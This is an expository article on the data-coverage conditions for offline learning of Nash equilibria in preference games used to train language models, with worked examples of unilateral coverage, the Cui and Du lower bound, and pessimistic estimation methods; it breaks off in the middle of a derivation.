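# Unilateral coverage: what data offline learning of Nash equilibria needs in preference games

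## What is a preference game, and what does it mean to solve one from fixed data?

A preference game is a two-player zero-sum game in which each player picks a policy, a rule (possibly a random one) for producing a response to a prompt. The payoff is the probability that a person prefers the first player's response to the second player's. Researchers who train language models use the game to define a goal without a numerical reward. The goal is to find a policy that wins at least half the time, in expectation, against any opponent. Game theorists call this an equilibrium policy, and some machine-learning researchers call it a von Neumann winner.

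Offline learning means looking for that policy in a fixed set of comparisons, without asking people for more. Success depends on which pairs of responses the comparisons include. The data requirement is mild for a single decision-maker and stricter for two players. Theorists have understood the single-player requirement since about 2021.

### Matrix games, equilibrium and the duality gap

The simplest zero-sum game is a table of numbers. The max player chooses a row, the min player chooses a column at the same moment, and the cell where they meet is the payoff, which the max player wants high and the min player wants low. For example:

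| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A mixed policy assigns a probability to each action, and the payoff of two mixed policies is the average of the cells, weighted by the probability of each. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. If the max player always chooses a1, the min player's best response is b2 and the payoff is 0. If the max player always chooses a2, the best response is b1 and the payoff is 0.2. A max player who chooses a1 one third of the time does better, getting 0.4 against both columns. The min player can hold the payoff to 0.4 by choosing each column half the time. Neither player can then gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium pair, and 0.4 is the value of the game. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that every finite zero-sum game has such a pair, because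 the highest payoff the max player can guarantee always equals the lowest payoff to which the min player can hold it.

The duality gap measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. Write V(μ, ν) for the payoff when the max player uses μ and the min player uses ν. Then

Gap(μ, ν) = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′).

This is the sum of what the two players could gain by best-responding to each other. In the table above, if the players choose a1 and b1, the max player has nothing to gain but the min player can lower the payoff from 0.8 to 0, so the gap is 0.8. If both players mix evenly, the payoff is 0.4. The max player still has nothing to gain, and the min player can lower the payoff to 0.3, so the gap is 0.1. The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) calls a pair an ε-approximate equilibrium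 when its gap is at most ε, and most results on offline games are stated in these terms.

A Markov game adds states and time steps to a matrix game. At each step, the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and actions determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies a mixed action for every state and step, and the payoff is the expected sum of the rewards. When one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a single-agent decision problem, so best response, equilibrium, value and duality gap all keep their meaning. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state and one step. A preference game for a language model also has one step, in which each player gives one response, but its state is a randomly drawn prompt.

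### The preference function and its game

A preference game can be written as a table whose rows and columns list the same responses. The entry in row a and column b is P(a, b), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response a to response b. (This probability also depends on the prompt, which the notation here leaves out.) It follows that P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a), and every response ties with itself at one half. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the same fact in matrix form, noting that the preference table plus its transpose is a table of ones. For two policies π and π′, P(π, π′) is the average of P(a, b) over prompts and over the responses that the policies produce.

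The symmetry of the game fixes its value at one half. Let v be the highest win rate that the max player can guarantee against every opponent. If the min player uses the policy that guarantees v, any opponent wins at most 1 − v of the time, and by symmetry no other policy guarantees a lower limit. By the minimax theorem, the guaranteed win rate equals this limit, so v = 1 − v and v is one half. A policy that guarantees this value is an equilibrium policy, and its expected win rate is at least one half against any opponent.

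A single policy can therefore be graded by one number, its shortfall, which is one half minus its worst-case win rate. If the worst-case win rate is w, the best opponent wins at rate 1 − w, and the duality gap of the policy played against itself is (1 − w) − w, which is twice the shortfall. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same symmetry to turn a guarantee for one player into a guarantee on the duality gap. Solving a preference game approximately therefore means finding one policy with a small shortfall.

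The name "von Neumann winner" comes from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), which studied an online problem where a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes only which of them wins. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, a single action that beats every other action, but often no such action exists. Dudík and colleagues let the learner randomize, which makes the preference table a symmetric zero-sum game, so every table has a von Neumann winner. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the unique von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues also preferred the concept to the Borda winner (the action with the best average record against a random opponent) and the Copeland winner (the action with the most pairwise victories), because adding identical copies of an action can change both of those.

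### Why a score cannot represent every preference

Most training from human preferences does not play this game. It fits a reward model, which gives each response a scalar score, and usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model to connect scores with choices. Under that model

P(a, b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))),

where R is the score, so the probability depends only on the difference R(a) − R(b). If people usually prefer a to b, then a must have the higher score, and preferences can never run in a circle.

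Groups of people can produce circles. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, give the example of asking an assistant how best to spend a Sunday, with three answers: go outdoors (A), read a book (B) or watch television (C). Suppose that one third of people rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's ranking is perfectly consistent. Yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A:

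| Win rate of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

No score can represent these preferences, because it would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A). This holds for any rule by which the higher score wins more often, not only the exponential formula. The game still has a solution, which is to give each answer one third of the time. This policy wins exactly half the time against each of A, B and C, so its shortfall is zero. A policy that always gives the same answer loses two thirds of the time to one of the others, a shortfall of 1/6.

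When preferences form a cycle, a small change in the population can change which answer maximizes a fitted score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) consider three groups of people, each with one strict preference and otherwise indifferent. In the letters used here, the first group prefers A to B, the second B to C and the third C to A. If the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, their formulas give an equilibrium policy that answers A 35 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 30 per cent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons gives B a slightly higher score than A or C, so a policy that maximizes the score always answers B, even though B loses to A in 65 per cent of comparisons. If the first group grows to a little over one third, the score-maximizing policy switches from B to A, while the equilibrium probabilities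 change by a few percentage points.

Munos and colleagues also prove that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the true preferences, the fitted scores depend on the distribution of responses in the data. Two teams that use the same annotators but sample responses differently could therefore rank the same responses differently.

These examples do not show how often real preferences form cycles. Ye and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the Bradley–Terry form reduces accuracy. They trained a score model and a pairwise model from the same starting point (LLaMA3-8B) on the same comparisons. On a reasoning test, the pairwise model picked the better response 94.8 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for the score model. On chat and safety tests, the two were within two points of each other. However, a pairwise model can score higher even if the data contain no cycles, because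 it processes both responses together.

### From the game to language models

Munos and colleagues applied the game to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback. They first train a preference model on comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would choose, then use a reinforcement-learning procedure to look for the equilibrium policy of that model. The procedure, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the starting policy. It converges to the equilibrium of a KL-regularized game, in which each player is also penalized for diverging from a fixed reference policy. They tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, with a large language model (PaLM 2) as the judge. The judge preferred the best Nash-MD variant to a conventional reward-trained baseline in about 60 per cent of comparisons. Munos and colleagues do not conclude from this that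 Nash-MD is superior, because the two systems learned from different kinds of evaluator.

Later work has mostly concerned convergence. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) note that the equilibrium of a regularized game does not guarantee a 50 per cent win rate against every opponent. Their algorithm solves a regularized game, moves the reference policy to the solution and repeats. They prove that this converges to an equilibrium of the original game, provided that one exists with the same support as the starting policy. In a synthetic game with three responses, it was the only one of the five methods they plotted that converged. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct it won at least 60.2 per cent of comparisons against every competing algorithm, though wins against particular opponents cannot by themselves confirm a worst-case guarantee. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*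 (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves fast convergence, measured by the duality gap, for a different update rule without regularization when some equilibrium gives every response positive probability.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game to diffusion models, which generate images, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) lists variants in which one player moves first or more than two players take part.

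All these convergence results take the preference function as given, either as an oracle the algorithm can query at will or as an already trained model. They show how to compute an equilibrium once the payoffs are available, whereas the offline problem is to learn about the payoffs from fixed data.

### The offline setting

An offline preference dataset is a list of records, each with a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. The rule that generated the responses is the behaviour policy. According to Ye and colleagues, it is typically the model the developers are about to improve or a more powerful proprietary model. The learner has only this list and cannot request labels for new pairs of responses. It must return a policy with a small shortfall under the true preference function.

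Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends less on the behaviour policy than a reward model does. This is true with unlimited data, where the best-fitting prediction for each pair that can occur is the true win rate, however rare the pair. With a finite dataset, as they acknowledge, the model's accuracy on a pair depends on how much data lies nearby. Errors matter because the second stage of the procedure searches for policies that the model rates highly, so it tends to find responses that the model overrates by accident.

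In the Sunday example, suppose the dataset holds many comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but only one of C with A. With probability one third, the annotator prefers A in that comparison. The learner then estimates that A beats both B and C, so the equilibrium of the estimated game is to answer A every time, although A actually loses to C two times in three. If the annotator prefers C instead, the estimated win rate of C over A is 100 per cent, while the true rate is two thirds. The estimated equilibrium then answers B 60 per cent of the time and has a shortfall of about 0.07. More comparisons of the other two pairs would not help in either case.

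*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes the same mechanism in language-model training. Comparisons cover only a limited part of the space of prompts and response pairs, so the data do not constrain the model elsewhere. Passive use would average over the model's errors there, but optimization amplifies them. The paper proposes training policies to search for doubtful pairs and sending those pairs to human annotators. This is sensible, but an offline learner by definition cannot collect new annotations, so it has to be careful about doubtful pairs instead.

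### What a single decision-maker needs

How well a careful learner can do depends on the data, and the single-agent case is the benchmark. The simplest single-agent problem is the bandit, which has one step and several actions, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is worse on average. The dataset records 999 pulls of arm 1 and one pull of arm 2.

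A learner that picks the arm with the highest observed average picks the wrong arm one time in four. This happens when the single pull of arm 2 gives a reward of 1. Arm 2 then has an observed average of 1, compared with 1/2 for arm 1, and the learner loses 1/4 in expected reward by choosing it. With many rarely tried arms, a lucky draw on at least one of them becomes likely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that on some bandits the expected loss of this rule stays at almost 0.3 however large the dataset, even though the best arm makes up more than 90 per cent of the data.

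Pessimism fixes the rule by subtracting a confidence width from each observed average before the learner picks the arm with the highest result. The width is the estimate's margin of error, and it shrinks as the arm appears more often. In the version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse, it is √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a))), where K is the number of arms, N(a) the number of pulls of arm a, and δ the tolerated probability of error. With two arms and δ = 0.001, the width is about 0.064 for arm 1 and about 2.04 for arm 2. The learner chooses arm 1 because its lower bound is 0.436, while arm 2's is −1.04 even after a lucky draw.

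The proof that this works in general takes one line. Let r(a) be the true average of an arm, r̂(a) the observed one and b(a) the width. Let â be the arm that the learner picks and a* any arm to compare it with. If every estimate lies within its width, then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*).

The outer inequalities hold because each estimate is within its width of the true value, and the middle one holds because the learner picked the arm with the highest lower bound. The loss against a* is therefore at most twice the width for a*. This bound does not depend on how often the data contain the other arms, because a poorly sampled arm has a large width, which can only stop the learner from choosing it.

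Rashidinejad and colleagues express this through a coverage coefficient C, which in a bandit is one divided by the comparison arm's share of the data. An arm with half of the data has C = 2, and an arm with one per cent has C = 100. The loss against the comparison arm is at most of order √(C/N) for N records, up to a logarithmic factor. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case when C is 2 or more. When C is below 2, the best arm fills more than half of the dataset, and copying the most frequent choice does far better. With states and time steps, C becomes the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, of how often the target policy visits a pair to how often it appears in the data, and a similar bound holds.

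This is single-policy coverage. For a single decision-maker, data on one good policy are enough to learn a policy that performs about as well. Uniform coverage, an older and much stronger condition, requires the data to include everything any policy might do. Under single-policy coverage, the guarantee extends only to policies that the data cover, so if the best arm never appears in the dataset, the learner has no way to find it.

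Cui and Du prove that a dataset covering only the equilibrium pair is not enough to learn the equilibrium of a two-player game, because the learner must also know what happens when either player deviates while the other keeps the same strategy.

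## Why is data on the equilibrium pair not enough?

Cui and Du prove the claim with two small games that differ in one payoff. Their dataset contains the equilibrium pair of both games but not the pair of actions on which the games differ. A learner therefore cannot tell which game the data came from, and any policies it returns are far from equilibrium in at least one game.

### Two games with identical data

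Both games have one step and two actions for each player.

| Game 1 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.75 |

| Game 2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 1 | 0.75 |

In game 1, b1 is the better action for the min player whatever the max player does, because 0.25 is lower than 0.5 and 0 is lower than 0.75. Against b1, the max player prefers a1, so the only equilibrium pair is (a1, b1), with value 0.25. In game 2, a2 is the better action for the max player whatever the min player does. Against a2, the min player prefers b2, because 0.75 is lower than 1, so the only equilibrium pair is (a2, b2), with value 0.75.

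The behaviour policy picks (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b2) equally often and never picks (a2, b1). The dataset therefore contains the equilibrium pair of each game, which is single-policy coverage, and one of the two deviations from each equilibrium, (a1, b2). The missing pair (a2, b1) is the max player's deviation in game 1 and the min player's deviation in game 2.

More data would not help, because the payoffs are deterministic and one visit to a pair reveals its payoff exactly. Once each of the three pairs has appeared, further records add no information, and the records look the same in both games.

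### The floor under the duality gap

Suppose the learner returns policies under which the max player plays a1 with probability p and the min player plays b1 with probability q. The dataset is the same in both games, so p and q are the same too.

In game 1, the max player's best response earns at least as much as a1 does:

0.25q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.25q.

The min player's best response holds the payoff at least as low as b1 does, which is 0.25p + 0(1 − p) = 0.25p. The duality gap is the difference between the two best-response payoffs, so

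Gap in game 1 ≥ 0.5 − 0.25(p + q).

In game 2, the max player can respond with a2 and earn q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 + 0.25q. The min player can respond with b2 and hold the payoff to 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.25p. Hence

Gap in game 2 ≥ 0.25(p + q).

The two lower bounds add up to 0.5, so at least one of the gaps is 0.25 or more. If the learner is random, p and q stand for average probabilities, and the same argument applies to the expected gap. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap is 1, and 0.25 is a quarter of that.

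The lower bound on the gap cannot be raised for these two games, because a learner that mixes evenly for both players has a gap of exactly 0.25 in each. Guessing one pair is riskier, since returning (a1, b1) gives no gap in game 1 but a gap of 0.75 in game 2, and returning (a2, b2) gives a gap of 0.75 in game 1 and none in game 2.

### Unilateral coverage and the theorem

The dataset violates unilateral coverage, which Cui and Du call unilateral concentration. A dataset covers a pair of policies if the behaviour policy has some chance of producing every state-action pair that those policies can reach. Let (μ*, ν*) be an equilibrium pair. Unilateral coverage means that the data cover (μ*, ν) for every policy ν of the min player, and (μ, ν*) for every policy μ of the max player. Checking deterministic deviations is enough, because any random deviation is a mixture of them.

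In a one-step game, unilateral coverage requires data on the rows and columns that the equilibrium uses. If the equilibrium is a single cell of the table, the data must contain every pair in that cell's row and column. With ten actions for each player, that is 19 pairs out of 100, while uniform coverage requires all 100. A mixed equilibrium uses several rows and columns, so the data must cover more of the table. If the equilibrium gives every action some probability, unilateral coverage is the same as uniform coverage. When a game has several equilibria, the data need to cover only one of them and its deviations. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) builds this into its definition by measuring coverage for whichever equilibrium the data cover best.

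Cui and Du consider all combinations of a one-step game and a behaviour policy in which at most one deterministic deviation is missing from the data and all the others appear reasonably often. They prove that for any learning algorithm, some combination in this class leaves a duality gap of at least 0.25, however many records the algorithm receives. Single-policy coverage is therefore not enough, since the data in the example satisfy it and also contain a deviation. The result extends to games with many steps by setting the payoffs to zero in all steps but one.

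The argument also extends to games with more actions. Cui and Du set the payoff to 0 when the max player uses a new action against b1 or b2, and to 1 when the min player uses a new action against a1 or a2. Each new action is then bad for the player who chooses it, and the two equilibria do not change. The data contain every pair in row a1 or a2 or in column b1 or b2, except (a2, b1). The published remark lists only the two rows, but the columns are also needed because they contain the max player's new deviations. The two lower bounds still add up to at least 0.5.

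In a turn-based game, the min player sees the max player's action before choosing. Cui and Du remark that the same example works there. The constant changes slightly because the min player can now respond differently to a1 and a2. The learner does best by playing a1 with probability 1/9, always answering a1 with b1, and answering a2 with b1 with probability 2/3. This leaves a gap of 2/9 in both games, and any positive lower bound on the gap is enough for the argument.

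### An equilibrium is a claim about alternatives

Single-policy coverage is enough for a single decision-maker because we can estimate a policy's value from data on that policy. In a game, a policy's value is its payoff against the opponent strategy that is worst for it. Many observations of (a1, b1) show a1's payoff against b1, but not the payoff a1 guarantees against every opponent strategy.

Confirming that (a1, b1) is an equilibrium requires two sets of observations, the row of a1 and the column of b1. The lowest payoff in the row is the least a1 can earn against any opponent, and the highest payoff in the column is the most any opponent can earn against b1. If both equal the payoff at (a1, b1), neither player can gain by changing its action, so the pair is an equilibrium. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) describe reasoning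 about what would happen if others deviated as a fundamental aspect of equilibrium.

In the example, the data contain the whole row of a1, so the learner knows that a1 guarantees the max player at least 0.25. The data also contain the whole column of b2, which shows that b2 limits the max player to at most 0.75. The value of the game therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and the data do not narrow it further. Let x be the unseen payoff. If x is below 0.25, the equilibrium is (a1, b1). If x is between 0.25 and 0.75, the equilibrium is (a2, b1), which is not in the dataset. If x is above 0.75, the equilibrium is (a2, b2).

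Pessimism solves the single-agent problem but does not close this range. A cautious max player assumes that the unseen payoff is 0 and plays a1, while a cautious min player assumes that it is 1 and plays b2. The pair (a1, b2) has a gap of 0.5 in both games. In game 1 the max player has chosen correctly but the min player has not, because the missing observation would have shown how well b1 protects the min player. In game 2 the min player has chosen correctly and the max player has not.

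Unilateral coverage includes deviations that no sensible player would make. In game 1, switching from a1 to a2 against b1 would lower the max player's payoff from 0.25 to 0, but the learner needs data on (a2, b1) to know that the switch is a mistake.

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where the learner sees demonstrations of good play but no payoffs. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, such as a navigation app that suggests routes to drivers. They construct a game in which the learner copies the expert perfectly at every state the expert visits, yet the agents' incentive to ignore the learner's recommendations grows with the length of the game. One state is reached only when an agent disobeys, so even unlimited demonstrations would not show what the expert would recommend there. *Learning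 Equilibria from Data* (2025) proves a related lower bound that holds even when the learner knows how the game moves from state to state.

Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, show that it is not enough to cover only the deviations that leave the deviating player no worse off against an equilibrium opponent. Their counterexample is a game with three states. From the starting state, the min player chooses whether the game moves to a state with reward 0 or to one where the max player gets 1 under equilibrium play. Moving to the second of these is a mistake against an equilibrium opponent, so equilibrium demonstrations never reach it. A learner trained on them does not know how to play in that state, and the min player can then gain by going there. The resulting gap grows with the length of the game and does not shrink with more demonstrations.

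### The concurrent result of Zhong and colleagues

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*. They also used a pair of games, with three actions for each player and payoffs between −1 and 1.

| Game A | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

| Game B | b1 | b2 | b3 |
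|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium is (a2, b2) in game A and (a3, b3) in game B. The dataset contains only these two pairs, and both pay 0 in both games. Suppose the learner's max player plays a1 and a2 with probabilities p1 and p2, and its min player plays b1 and b2 with probabilities q1 and q2. The duality gap is 2 − p2 − q2 in game A and p1 + p2 + q1 + q2 in game B. The two gaps add up to at least 2, so one of them is at least 1. This is half of the largest gap possible with these payoffs, which is a larger relative error than in Cui and Du's example.

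The data in this example, however, lack all four deviations from the equilibrium in each game. The example therefore proves that single-policy coverage is not enough, but leaves open whether a condition between single-policy and unilateral coverage would be, such as one requiring most of the deviations. In Cui and Du's example, only one deviation is missing and learning still fails, which settles the question.

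Zhong and colleagues use game A to show which observations would be enough. If the data contain the row of a2 and the column of b2, five pairs in all, the learner can confirm that a2 and b2 are best responses to each other, whatever the other four payoffs are.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a second lower bound, for linear games, in which payoffs and state changes depend linearly on known features of the state and actions. They define relative uncertainty, the learner's margin of error along the equilibrium and its deviations, and prove that on some games no algorithm can make the expected gap much smaller than this quantity. They take this as proof that no coverage condition weaker than theirs is enough. Cui and Du reply that the result does not show that every weaker condition makes learning impossible.

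The construction behind this second bound supports Cui and Du. In its games, the min player's actions have no effect, so the max player faces a single-agent problem, and the data contain the relevant deviations in roughly equal numbers. The bound limits how fast the error can fall as those observations accumulate. It has little bearing on data that lack a deviation altogether, which is the case Cui and Du's two games address.

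### What "necessary" means

Cui and Du describe unilateral coverage as the minimal assumption that allows an equilibrium to be learned, meaning that learning is possible under it but not under any weaker assumption. They add in a footnote that other minimal assumptions may exist, because not every pair of assumptions can be ranked by strength.

The theorem is about a whole class of games. It rules out any guarantee that would hold for every game in the class while allowing one deviation to go unseen. It does not follow that learning fails in every game with an unseen deviation. Suppose that a dataset contains only (a1, b1) and (a1, b2), that both pay 1, and that 1 is the highest payoff possible. Nothing is known about a2, so the data miss the max player's deviations from every equilibrium. Yet the learner can return (a1, b1) with a gap of exactly zero. The min player cannot lower the payoff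 by switching to b2, and the max player cannot do better than 1 whatever a2 pays. (If the data also contained (a2, b2), unilateral coverage would hold through the equilibrium (a1, b2).)

So "no weaker assumption" is slightly too strong if read literally, because a condition that added this one game to those with unilateral coverage would be weaker and still sufficient. The theorem excludes only weaker conditions that depend on which pairs appear in the data and not on their payoffs.

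Later papers often repeat the claim without this qualification. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) cites Cui and Du to say that unilateral coverage is necessary, and contrasts this with the single-agent case. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022) applies the claim to games with many players whose interests are not strictly opposed. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and calls unilateral coverage necessary for "any meaningful guarantees". This is an overstatement, because even in Cui and Du's two games, the learner that mixes evenly has a gap of 0.25, well below the maximum of 1.

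Zhang and colleagues more precisely call unilateral coverage necessary in the worst case. Their error bound trades off how well the data cover a deviation against how close that deviation is to a best response, rather than depending on the worst estimation error over all deviations. The resulting condition is never more demanding than unilateral coverage, is equivalent to it in the worst case, and is much easier to meet in some games.

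The theorem also assumes that each payoff is a separate unknown. If the learner knows how payoffs relate to each other, it can sometimes work out the missing one. Suppose it knew that every payoff was the sum of a number for the row and a number for the column. The unseen payoff would then be 0.75 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the equilibrium would be (a2, b1). Neither of Cui and Du's games has this form. Because such structure can fill in missing payoffs, Zhong and colleagues require the data to be informative about the features of the equilibrium and its deviations, but not to contain every such pair. Real payoffs may not have a structure that makes this possible, and a wrong assumption about it could give a wrong equilibrium.

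Unilateral coverage may not be enough outside Markov games. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) studies extensive-form games, which represent play as a tree of successive moves. It proves that covering only the equilibrium is insufficient there too, and that its own model-based algorithm can miss the equilibrium even under unilateral coverage. The second result does not rule out that other algorithms could find it.

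The condition is difficult to use in practice because it refers to the equilibrium the learner is trying to find. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) calls this a circularity. People who collect data cannot know beforehand which pairs they will need, because this depends on the payoffs. Suppose the three observed pairs in Cui and Du's example had payoffs of 0.75 for (a1, b1), 0.5 for (a1, b2) and 0.25 for (a2, b2). Then (a1, b2) would be an equilibrium whatever the payoff of (a2, b1), and those three pairs would be enough for the learner.

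However, the learner can check some of this once it has the data. With the altered payoffs, the data cover the whole row of a1 and the whole column of b2, which shows that neither player gains by leaving (a1, b2). With the original payoffs, (a1, b2) is still the only pair whose row and column are both fully covered, but the max player would gain by switching to a2 and the min player by switching to b1. The learner can therefore tell that it has not found an equilibrium, but not where the equilibrium is.

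## How do paired pessimistic and optimistic estimates find the equilibrium?

A learner that knows the payoffs exactly can confirm an equilibrium by checking its row and column. Real data are noisy, so the learner knows each observed payoff only to within a confidence width, and for an action pair missing from the data it knows only the range of possible payoffs. The standard offline method handles both problems by solving two games. It takes the max player's policy from the game with the lowest payoffs that fit the data, and the min player's policy from the game with the highest. Cui and Du published a version in early 2022, as did Zhong and colleagues.

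### The lower and upper games

Take a one-step game with payoffs between 0 and 1. For each pair (a, b) in the data, the learner computes the average observed payoff r̂(a, b) and a confidence width w(a, b). The width can be the one used for bandits, with pairs in place of arms. The learner then fills in two tables:

L(a, b) = max(r̂(a, b) − w(a, b), 0)

U(a, b) = min(r̂(a, b) + w(a, b), 1)

If a pair has no records, its entry is 0 in L and 1 in U. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true payoff lies between its two entries.

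The learner then solves each table as a game. The lower game L has an equilibrium pair (μ̂, νL) with value vL, and the upper game U has an equilibrium pair (μU, ν̂) with value vU. The learner returns μ̂ and ν̂ and discards νL and μU. A computer can solve each game quickly as a linear program, even when the tables are large.

The upper game uses the highest plausible payoffs, which are optimistic for the max player but the worst case for the min player, who wants low payoffs. A min-player policy that keeps the payoff low in the upper game is therefore cautious, and Cui and Du call the added width a kind of pessimism too. If we define the min player's reward as one minus the payoff, its lowest plausible value is 1 − U(a, b), so the min player does in the upper game what the max player does in the lower game.

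Online learning usually does the reverse, with the max player acting on the upper estimates. The player then tends to choose pairs it knows little about, and the new records correct the estimates. An offline learner gets no new records, so its overestimates go uncorrected and it acts on them. Zhang and colleagues note that replacing optimism with pessimism in an existing online algorithm for zero-sum games gives the offline method.

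In a preference game, the learner needs to solve only one of the two games. If the estimates satisfy P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a) and each pair has the same width in either order, then U(a, b) = 1 − L(b, a). The min player's problem in the upper game is then the same as the max player's problem in the lower game, so one policy works for both players and vU = 1 − vL.

### What the interval reports

The two values bound the quality of the returned policies. Every true payoff is at least its entry in L, so μ̂ earns at least vL in the true game against any opponent. Every true payoff is at most its entry in U, so ν̂ holds any opponent to at most vU. Therefore

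Gap(μ̂, ν̂) ≤ vU − vL,

and the value of the true game lies in the interval [vL, vU]. The learner can compute this interval from the data alone.

For example, Game 1 of the lower bound has payoffs of 0.25 and 0.5 in row a1 and 0 and 0.75 in row a2, and its only equilibrium pair is (a1, b1). Suppose the payoffs are win probabilities and, for every pair in the data, the observed average equals the true payoff and the width is 0.05. With four pairs and δ = 0.05, a width of 0.05 takes about 1,015 records per pair.

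Suppose first that only (a2, b2) is missing.

| Lower game | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 |

| Upper game | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| a2 | 0.05 | 1 |

In the lower game, a1 is better for the max player against either column, and b1 is the min player's best response, so vL = 0.20. In the upper game, b1 is better for the min player against either row, and a1 is the max player's best response, so vU = 0.30. The interval is therefore [0.20, 0.30], and the learner returns the true equilibrium pair, (a1, b1), even though one payoff is missing from the data.

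Now suppose that only (a2, b1) is missing, as in Cui and Du's dataset.

| Lower game | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.70 |

| Upper game | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| a2 | 1 | 0.80 |

The equilibrium of the lower game is (a1, b1), with value 0.20, and that of the upper game is (a2, b2), with value 0.80. The learner takes a1 from the lower game and b2 from the upper and returns (a1, b2), with the interval [0.20, 0.80]. The true gap of this pair is 0.5. More records of the other three pairs would narrow the interval only to [0.25, 0.75].

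In both examples, three of the four pairs have the same amount of data. The interval is narrow in the first and wide in the second because only the second dataset lacks a unilateral deviation from the equilibrium. An interval can also be wide because the dataset has too few records of the pairs it covers, but then more records of those pairs would narrow it.

The second example also shows why the learner discards half of each solution. Taking both policies from the lower game would give (a1, b1), which is correct in game 1 but has a gap of 0.75 in game 2, where the unseen payoff is 1. In the lower game, b1 looks good for the min player whatever the max player does, but only because that table sets the unseen payoff to 0. The discarded policies, a2 and b1, make up the unseen pair, which would be the one to sample if the learner could collect one more batch of records.

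A missing deviation does not always produce such a large gap. Suppose only (a1, b2) is missing from game 1. The max player's best policy in the lower game is then to play a1 with probability 7/9, the min player's best policy in the upper game is still b1, and the interval is about [0.16, 0.30]. The true gap is about 0.06, far below the 0.5 of the previous case, though more records of the other pairs would not eliminate it.

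The pessimistic method does not always find the best policies for a given dataset. When (a2, b1) is missing, the gap is half as large when both players mix evenly as when they play (a1, b2). The method does not find the even mix because it evaluates the two players separately, setting the unseen payoff to 0 for one and 1 for the other, although no single game has both values. Even with exact payoffs for the other pairs, the resulting bound on the gap is 0.75 for even mixing, compared with 0.5 for (a1, b2).

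### Why only unilateral deviations enter the guarantee

The interval certifies a result after the learner has seen the data. To predict which data will lead to a good result, we need a bound in terms of the widths. Let (μ*, ν*) be an equilibrium pair of the true game and v* its value. Write V(μ, ν) for the true payoff of two policies, L(μ, ν) for their payoff in the lower game, and w(μ, ν) for the average width over the pairs they play. For an unseen pair, the estimate and the width are both 1/2, so the lower and upper entries are 0 and 1, as before.

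Assume that every true payoff lies within its width of the estimate. Then the payoff that μ̂ guarantees satisfies

min over ν of V(μ̂, ν)

≥ min over ν of L(μ̂, ν)

= L(μ̂, νL)

≥ L(μ*, νL)

≥ V(μ*, νL) − 2w(μ*, νL)

≥ v* − 2w(μ*, νL).

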